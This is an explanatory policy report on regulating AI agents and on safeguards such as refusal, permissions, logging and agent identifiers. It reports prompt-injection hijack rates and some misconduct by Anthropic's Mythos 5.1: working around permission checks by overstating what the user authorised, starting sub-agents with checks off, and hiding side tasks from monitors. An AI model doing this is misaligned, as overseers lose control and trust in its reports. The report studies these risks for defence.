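| Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies will hire auditors a month before they must have any standards to audit, which is a little odd. The committees may also meet before the standards are in place, and they may have no audit to read, because the companies have set no date for finishing one. The standards are "internal", so each company could write its own, though all six have agreed to meet regularly and develop common ones. None of the five commitments is to publish the auditors' findings.

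Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Singapore has started to address this. In October, IMDA announced a scheme to accredit firms that test AI, along with a guide to testing agents, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

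The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The promises may still be slightly enforceable, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a signatory that falsely advertised an independent audit.

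The accord's most relevant promise for agents concerns models entering systems in unintended ways, which covers break-ins like those at Hugging Face. But the accord applies to companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. It leaves out most of the businesses that IMDA's advice is for, which connect those models to email accounts and payment systems.

The US government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. The framework was still confidential in September, when advocacy groups asked Trump to release it, according to ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Without the text, outsiders couldn't tell what the reviews covered.

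### Three proposals in Congress

None of the three main proposals for regulating advanced AI had become law by early December 2026. The publication Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stricter state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

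The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The economic argument for this is fairly strong, because developers might otherwise underinvest in protecting people who aren't their customers. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's agents cause $10 million of damage a year to third parties, and a safeguard costing $4 million would prevent half of it. Adding the safeguard would save the company $1 million if it had to pay for all the damage, but would cost it $4 million with no savings if it paid for none.

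A lot would depend on the word "unintended". In a phishing campaign the agent does what its user wants, so the victims would probably gain nothing. In the matplotlib case, the developer's liability could depend on whether the operator had ordered the attack, which no outsider has been able to establish. Developers might dispute intention in many cases, since they rarely see what users privately tell an agent.

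It also matters whether the victim must prove that the developer was careless. If so, an open-source volunteer would have to show that a large company's training was inadequate, probably with the help of expensive experts. If not, a developer might have to pay for harm caused mostly by someone else's decisions. In the British security test, for example, the institute had turned off the developers' filters and given the agents internet access. A fair rule would let the developer recover part of the cost from whoever made such choices.

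Damage to the agent's own user, such as a deleted database, would presumably not count as harm to a third party. A business in that position would depend on its contract with the supplier.

### "The AI did it"

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defense in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada in effect made a similar argument when it suggested that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot said, and a Canadian tribunal rejected it without needing a special law.

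The Californian law creates no new liability. A victim still has to show that the defendant broke a legal duty and caused the harm, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. If an agent sends an applicant's medical details to a stranger, the retailer, the software firm and the AI company can still blame one another, though they can't blame the agent. The law also doesn't help a victim who can't find out who ran the agent.

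### Federal standards for agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops voluntary technical standards. In January 2026 it asked the public for advice on securing agents. The following month it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards and research on agents' security and identity.

An earlier NIST experiment shows why such standards need regular updates. In January 2025, its staff reported on attempts to hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it would read. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while a new one that testers developed for the agent's model worked 81%. An agent could therefore have passed a test based on the older attacks and still been easy to hijack.

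NIST can't punish a company that ignores its work. Its standards could still become important if big customers put them in contracts or Congress refers to them in a law.

### Binding rules in China

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. They apply to services that produce text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, and make the provider responsible for that content. Since September 2025, further rules have required labels on AI-generated content, some visible and some hidden in the file.

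Both sets of rules can apply to an agent that writes messages for the public. But they were designed around the content AI produces rather than the actions it takes, so they fit a misleading post better than a mistaken payment. The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they probably wouldn't cover a company's internal agent for ranking job applicants.

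### Speed and enforcement

| | Singapore's framework | White House accord | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it address agents? | Yes, throughout | Mainly through the models inside them | Yes, as one kind of AI |
| Who answers for harm? | The organisation, under existing law | Not specified | Whoever is liable under existing law |
| Who can enforce it? | Nobody directly | Nobody directly | Injured people, in court |
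| Does it cover lost jobs? | No | No | No |

None of the three would help somebody who loses work to an agent. IMDA's list of five kinds of harm includes mistaken or unauthorised actions and data breaches, but not job loss. It does advise employers to maintain their staff's skills, partly so the business can continue if an agent fails. Singapore's ministry expects agents to free employees for "higher value activities", which assumes employers will keep them. In the United States, the main proposals on job loss are separate bills on layoff reporting, benefits and taxes.

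The best argument for voluntary guidance is that governments can issue and update it quickly. IMDA published its first version in January 2026, and by late May it had added risks from interacting agents and advice on OpenClaw, a scaffold that hardly anyone had heard of at the start of the year. By contrast, the EU's duties on high-risk uses will take effect more than six years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Companies may also be more willing to describe their problems to an agency that is unlikely to fine them. A badly written law could stop a small business from using agents at all, whereas the business can ignore advice that doesn't suit it.

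However, careful companies are the most likely to follow voluntary advice, and they probably need it least. Few of the products that Staufer and colleagues studied had agent-specific safety evaluations, although nothing prevented their developers from publishing them. Safeguards also cost money and delay releases, so a company that adopts them can lose customers to one that doesn't. The six signatories of the White House accord compete with one another, and any of them could decide that keeping a promise has become too expensive.

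Guidance is also a poor way to collect information that companies would rather keep private. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mostly by Chinese institutions, assessed 24 countries from public documents. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The same was true of arrangements for limiting what AI systems have permission to do.

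Technical advice on permissions and testing may need to change every few months, which is a good reason to leave it to agencies like IMDA and NIST. A duty to report serious incidents would not go out of date so quickly. Governments could impose that duty now and use the reports to decide which voluntary measures are worth requiring.

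## Technical safeguards that limit and trace agents

Incident reporting and lawsuits depend on engineering as well as law, because a company has to notice an incident before it can report it, and a victim has to know whom to sue. The four main technical safeguards are models that refuse harmful tasks, permissions that restrict what an agent can do, logs of its actions, and identifiers that connect those actions to whoever runs it. Refusal and permissions can prevent harm, while logs and identifiers mostly help people trace it afterwards. These safeguards do little about lost jobs, because an agent's owner is allowed to use it to replace a clerk.

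### Refusing harmful tasks

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters that block some incoming requests. These safeguards protect mainly against deliberate misuse.

Early refusal tests checked how a chatbot answered a dangerous request. *AgentHarm* (2024) gives an agent simulated tools and asks it to carry out malicious multi-step tasks, including fraud, harassment and disinformation. The score reflects how much of the task the agent completes, so a model that agrees to commit fraud but fails counts as less harmful than one that succeeds. The researchers kept 30% of the tasks private so they wouldn't leak into training data.

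SafeArena, a test from 2025, does something similar for agents that use a browser. Its 250 harmful tasks run on working copies of four websites, including a forum and an online shop, and cover misinformation, harassment, cybercrime, other illegal activity and social bias. It also has 250 harmless tasks, which help show whether an agent that did no harm refused or was incapable of the task. In the first results, an agent running on GPT-4o completed about a third of the harmful tasks. That model dates from 2024, so the figure is now mostly of historical interest.

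Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reports test results from September 2026. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra filters it applies for customers.

| Model | Refused malicious coding requests | Helped with permitted security requests | Refused harmful computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
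| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

The coding test has 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware. Anthropic ran each one ten times, and Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse in about 59 of the 610 attempts. The computer test has 112 tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, and Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse 16 of them. Unlike *AgentHarm*'s scores, these refusal rates don't measure how much harm the agent would have done after agreeing.

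Opus 5 was the worst of the four models at refusing malicious coding requests and the best at refusing harmful computer tasks, so a good score on one kind of task doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response to 299 of 300 improper requests about elections, but those requests asked only for text.

In another Anthropic test, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training ran two simulated influence campaigns lasting several weeks. One was meant to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and the other to inflame divisions within a country. The median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for a version of Mythos 5 with similarly reduced safety training. The normal models refused both tasks. The released model presumably has much the same ability, so preventing such misuse depends heavily on its training and filters. The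 campaigns' targets were also simulated, and Anthropic rightly says that real people might be harder to persuade.

Refusal fails when a harmful task looks like an ordinary one, as it did in the first phishing experiment and on the fraudulent dating apps. A model that refused anything that might be part of a fraud would be useless to an honest person who wants to email a supplier.

### Judging whether an agent behaved safely

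Refusal rates are only as reliable as the marking of agents' responses. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission tested how well people and AI models can judge agents. Two unnamed models attempted tasks involving fraud or the leaking of sensitive information. The organisers translated the tasks from English into eight other languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu, with 156 tasks in each language.

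Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent, but some of these involved a file with hidden instructions to steal data or money, and others were so vague that a careless agent might send information to the wrong person. Two other models judged the full record of each attempt, and human evaluators then graded the same records.

Human evaluators judged that the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. Not all the failures involved harm, because agents also failed if they refused an innocent task or, in some cases, could not finish one. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. The scores therefore mix dangerous agents with incompetent ones, a problem that *AgentHarm*'s scoring is meant to avoid.

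In 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, the AI judges disagreed with the human evaluators about whether an agent had passed. One task was to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account. The humans recognised this as malicious, but the AI judges classified it as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The humans failed it for having done part of the task, while some AI judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

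The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans, except in Mandarin. A developer that relied on such a judge would tend to overestimate how safe its agents are. But the human evaluators also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Some agents also seemed to notice that the test was artificial. One invented an identity and used it to apply for a Social Security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

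With 156 tasks and a single run in each language, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages and say the exercise was mainly about testing methods. The models seem to date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better judges. The disagreement over what counts as safe would remain, because it is partly about values.

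### What developers publish about safety

Most companies that sell agents publish no such results. Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates for their index and kept 30 general-purpose products: 12 chat applications, 13 business platforms and five browser agents. They recorded 45 facts about each from public information available at the end of 2025, then gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Only four companies sent substantive comments.

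| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results published | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Third-party testing documented | 3 |
| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| Isolated environment for the agent documented | 9 |

Eight of the 45 facts sought for each of the 30 agents concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no information for 135 of these 240 entries (56%). Information was missing most often for business platforms (66%) and least often for chat applications (44%). Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight facts.

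A company with an empty entry may still have done testing, since the researchers didn't test the agents themselves and companies may share results privately with customers. But nine of the 30 did publish scores for what their agents can do, so some companies will publish test results when these help sell the product. The findings are also almost a year old, and companies may have published more since.

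### Limited permissions and human approval

Permissions don't depend on the model's judgement, because the scaffold can block what the model requests. For example, it could let an agent prepare payments but require a person's approval before any money moves. This limits the damage from mistakes and from strangers who hijack the agent, but it doesn't stop a fraudster who is using the agent, because the fraudster will approve its fraudulent emails.

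An agent without tools for irreversible actions may still mislead its user, as Stein points out, but it can't delete a database itself.

Permissions are hardest to set for general tools. If an agent's browser is signed in to the company's webmail, the agent can send email even though nobody gave it an email tool. To prevent this, the owner has to restrict which websites the browser can visit and what it can do there, which takes more work and makes the agent less useful.

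A capable agent may also bypass a faulty restriction. In internal use, Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started sub-agents with the checks turned off. Anthropic says that such behaviour was aimed at finishing the user's task and occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million outputs.

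Automation bias, which IMDA warns about, weakens approval by leading people to click "yes" without reading. Suppose an agent asks its owner to approve 200 actions a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. The owner will see about one harmful request per working week, among 999 harmless ones. Reading all 200 requests at 20 seconds each would take more than an hour a day, and most people would probably stop reading long before the harmful one arrived.

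The best solution is for agents to ask for approval less often. If an agent needs approval only for payments and for emails to new recipients, its owner might get five requests a day and could spend a minute on each. Each request should show the actual recipient and text, because an agent's summary could omit something important. A company could also plant an occasional bad request to check whether its reviewers are paying attention, as universities do with phishing drills.

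Agent products differ widely in when they ask for approval. Staufer and colleagues found that three developer tools ask before editing files or running commands, while four browser agents ask only at risky steps such as signing in or paying. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval at checkout. Perplexity's Comet, an AI browser, carried on without asking after it had started. HubSpot's business agents need approval by default, but those that start automatically, for instance when a customer's record changes, can run without it.

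Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had none, although their agents could run unattended.

### Activity logs and real-time monitoring

A log records what goes into an agent and what comes out. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that several organisations can each keep a log. An email service can record that an account sent 3,000 messages in an hour, while the company running the agent can record the instruction that caused them. Logs help investigators after any harm, whether it began with a criminal, a mistake or a hijacked agent.

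Logging becomes harder when agents pass work to one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording every action and every handover between agents, and giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, because otherwise nobody can tell which of several identical agents made a mistake. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires this kind of logging.

A log can't prevent harm unless someone reads it in time, as the UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026. Chan and colleagues treat real-time monitoring as separate from logging: software checks each action as it happens and can pause the agent. Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit. It is less useful for slow harms, such as a recruitment agent gradually becoming biased, which may be visible only in years of records.

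Logs often include the model's written reasoning, which is not always trustworthy. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Investigators should give more weight to the record of an agent's actions than to its reasoning.

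The main objection to logs is that they threaten privacy. A full log of a personal assistant could show its owner's illnesses, debts and friendships, and a government could demand to see it. Chan and colleagues reply that companies should collect more only where the risk is greater, and that most people who need information from logs don't need names. A regulator might get totals and a researcher might get records without names, while the police might get a named person's records only after showing a good reason.

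These limits are sensible, but they don't remove the conflict between privacy and tracing. Some business customers pay for services that keep no logs. Google offered one such arrangement, though it still kept logs for 72 hours because the service needed them to work. Deleting logs this quickly is better for privacy, but a victim of fraud may not notice for weeks, when the logs are already gone. A reasonable compromise would be to keep records of payments and messages to strangers longer than other records, and to leave out the content where possible.

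Payroll records can't show whether agents are replacing young workers. If companies that run agents published anonymous totals showing which kinds of work businesses give the agents, economists would have a better chance of finding out.

### One harmful email, with and without an identifier

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running agent an ID, somewhat like an aircraft's tail number. The ID would include a unique code for the system and session. It would also contain or link to information about the agent, such as its safety documents, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created.

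Suppose Inês keeps the books for a building firm in Porto. A fraudster's AI agent writes and sends her an email that seems to come from a regular supplier, asking her to pay the next invoice into a new account. She pays €9,000, and two weeks later the real supplier asks where its money is.

Without an identifier, Inês doesn't know that an agent was involved. The police ask the email service who sent the message, and get an invented name and the internet address of a data centre. A company there runs agents for thousands of customers, and its records may not show which agent sent this email. If the fraudster's main agent had divided the work among sub-agents at three companies, the police would have to repeat their enquiries at each, and might never connect the sub-agents to each other.

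If the email service required an ID from every agent that uses it, Inês's email program could warn her that an agent sent the message, which might be enough to make her phone the supplier. If she paid anyway, the police could give the ID to the company that ran the sub-agent. The sub-agent's ID would lead to the main agent, and the company that runs the main agent could look up the customer, after receiving a warrant if the law requires one. The other victims' reports would lead to the same customer.

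The police then have a customer account, but it might not lead them to the culprit. The fraudster may have given a false name or used somebody else's stolen access, as the lone political activist did. Chan and colleagues therefore say that an ID should not be the only evidence against anyone.

They also expect the benefit to be modest. In their example of scam phone calls, they conclude that IDs would save investigators time but might not let them do anything new, since the police could already trace internet addresses. The links between agents seem more valuable than this example suggests. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), the access tokens that many online services use today can't connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it, or follow one agent across several services.

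IDs would also let a service block one misbehaving agent without cutting off every other customer of the company that runs it.

### Standards in use by late 2026

The most developed method of identifying agents is designed for websites. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes a protocol in which the company running an agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key on its web domain. The agent uses the secret key to sign every request it sends to a website, and the website checks the signature against the public key. An impostor that copies the agent's name still can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

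At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 products in the index that signed its requests. Seven published a stable name and a list of internet addresses for websites to check, while six identified themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Adoption of signing has grown slowly since then. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026, without announcing it, but that few of the agent's requests were signed by the end of the month.

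Such a signature shows which company's agent is visiting, but not which customer sent it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports on a partial solution called a hashed user ID, a code that stands for one customer without giving a name. A shop could use it to block one abusive customer and still serve the agent's other users.

None of this would have helped Inês much, because it covers website visits rather than email. Email has had its own signatures for years, but they only prove which domain sent a message, and a fraudster can register a domain that resembles the supplier's.

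Broader standards are still under discussion. In February 2026, NIST published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asking how businesses should identify agents and control their access. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). On 10 November, the Linux Foundation added the Agent Name Service to the open-source projects it hosts. *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (3BL Media, 2026) describes the service as an open standard that uses the internet's existing domain name system to verify agents.

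Identifying agents was also a recurring problem at a November meeting of the IETF, the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying agents would mean for the people they represent. Chan and colleagues share this worry. Businesses could use a lasting ID to follow a person's agent from site to site, as they do with cookies, or to rank customers and unfairly refuse some. Using a different ID on each site would reduce the tracking, as it would for proof that an account is human, but it would also make fraud across several services harder to trace.

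### Criminals who don't register

Chan and colleagues argue that the services agents rely on can require identifiers, which is their reply to the objection that criminals won't use them. A telephone company could refuse to connect calls from an agent without an ID, and a bank could refuse large payments from one. They compare this with secure web connections, which became normal without a central authority requiring them, partly because browsers began to warn people about websites that lacked them.

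The reply is convincing for services built for agents. It is weaker for email, which people also use without an agent ID, so an unregistered agent could pass for a person. Email services would do better to limit how many strangers any unidentified account can contact. With a limit of 50 a day, one account would have needed more than two months to send the 3,310 personalised emails that the software at TU Braunschweig sent. Few people would notice such a limit, and a business with a good reason to send more could identify itself.

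ID requirements could also shut out honest hobbyists who run their own agents. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service that issues IDs to them, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. They recommend first experimenting with IDs where agents move money or contact people, and letting agents without IDs keep some access.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem, because whoever runs one privately controls the whole system and can remove the model's tendency to refuse, grant it every permission and keep no logs. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could watch for very large deployments. This might catch someone running thousands of agents, but the phishing software at TU Braunschweig needed only about 50 hours on one rented graphics processor, which no provider would notice among its ordinary customers.

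Safeguards can still work where a private agent has to deal with somebody else's system. A fraudster needs an email service to reach Inês and a bank to receive her money. If her bank had checked that the name on the new account matched the supplier's, or had held the first payment to it for a day, she would have had a good chance of keeping the €9,000, whichever model wrote the email.
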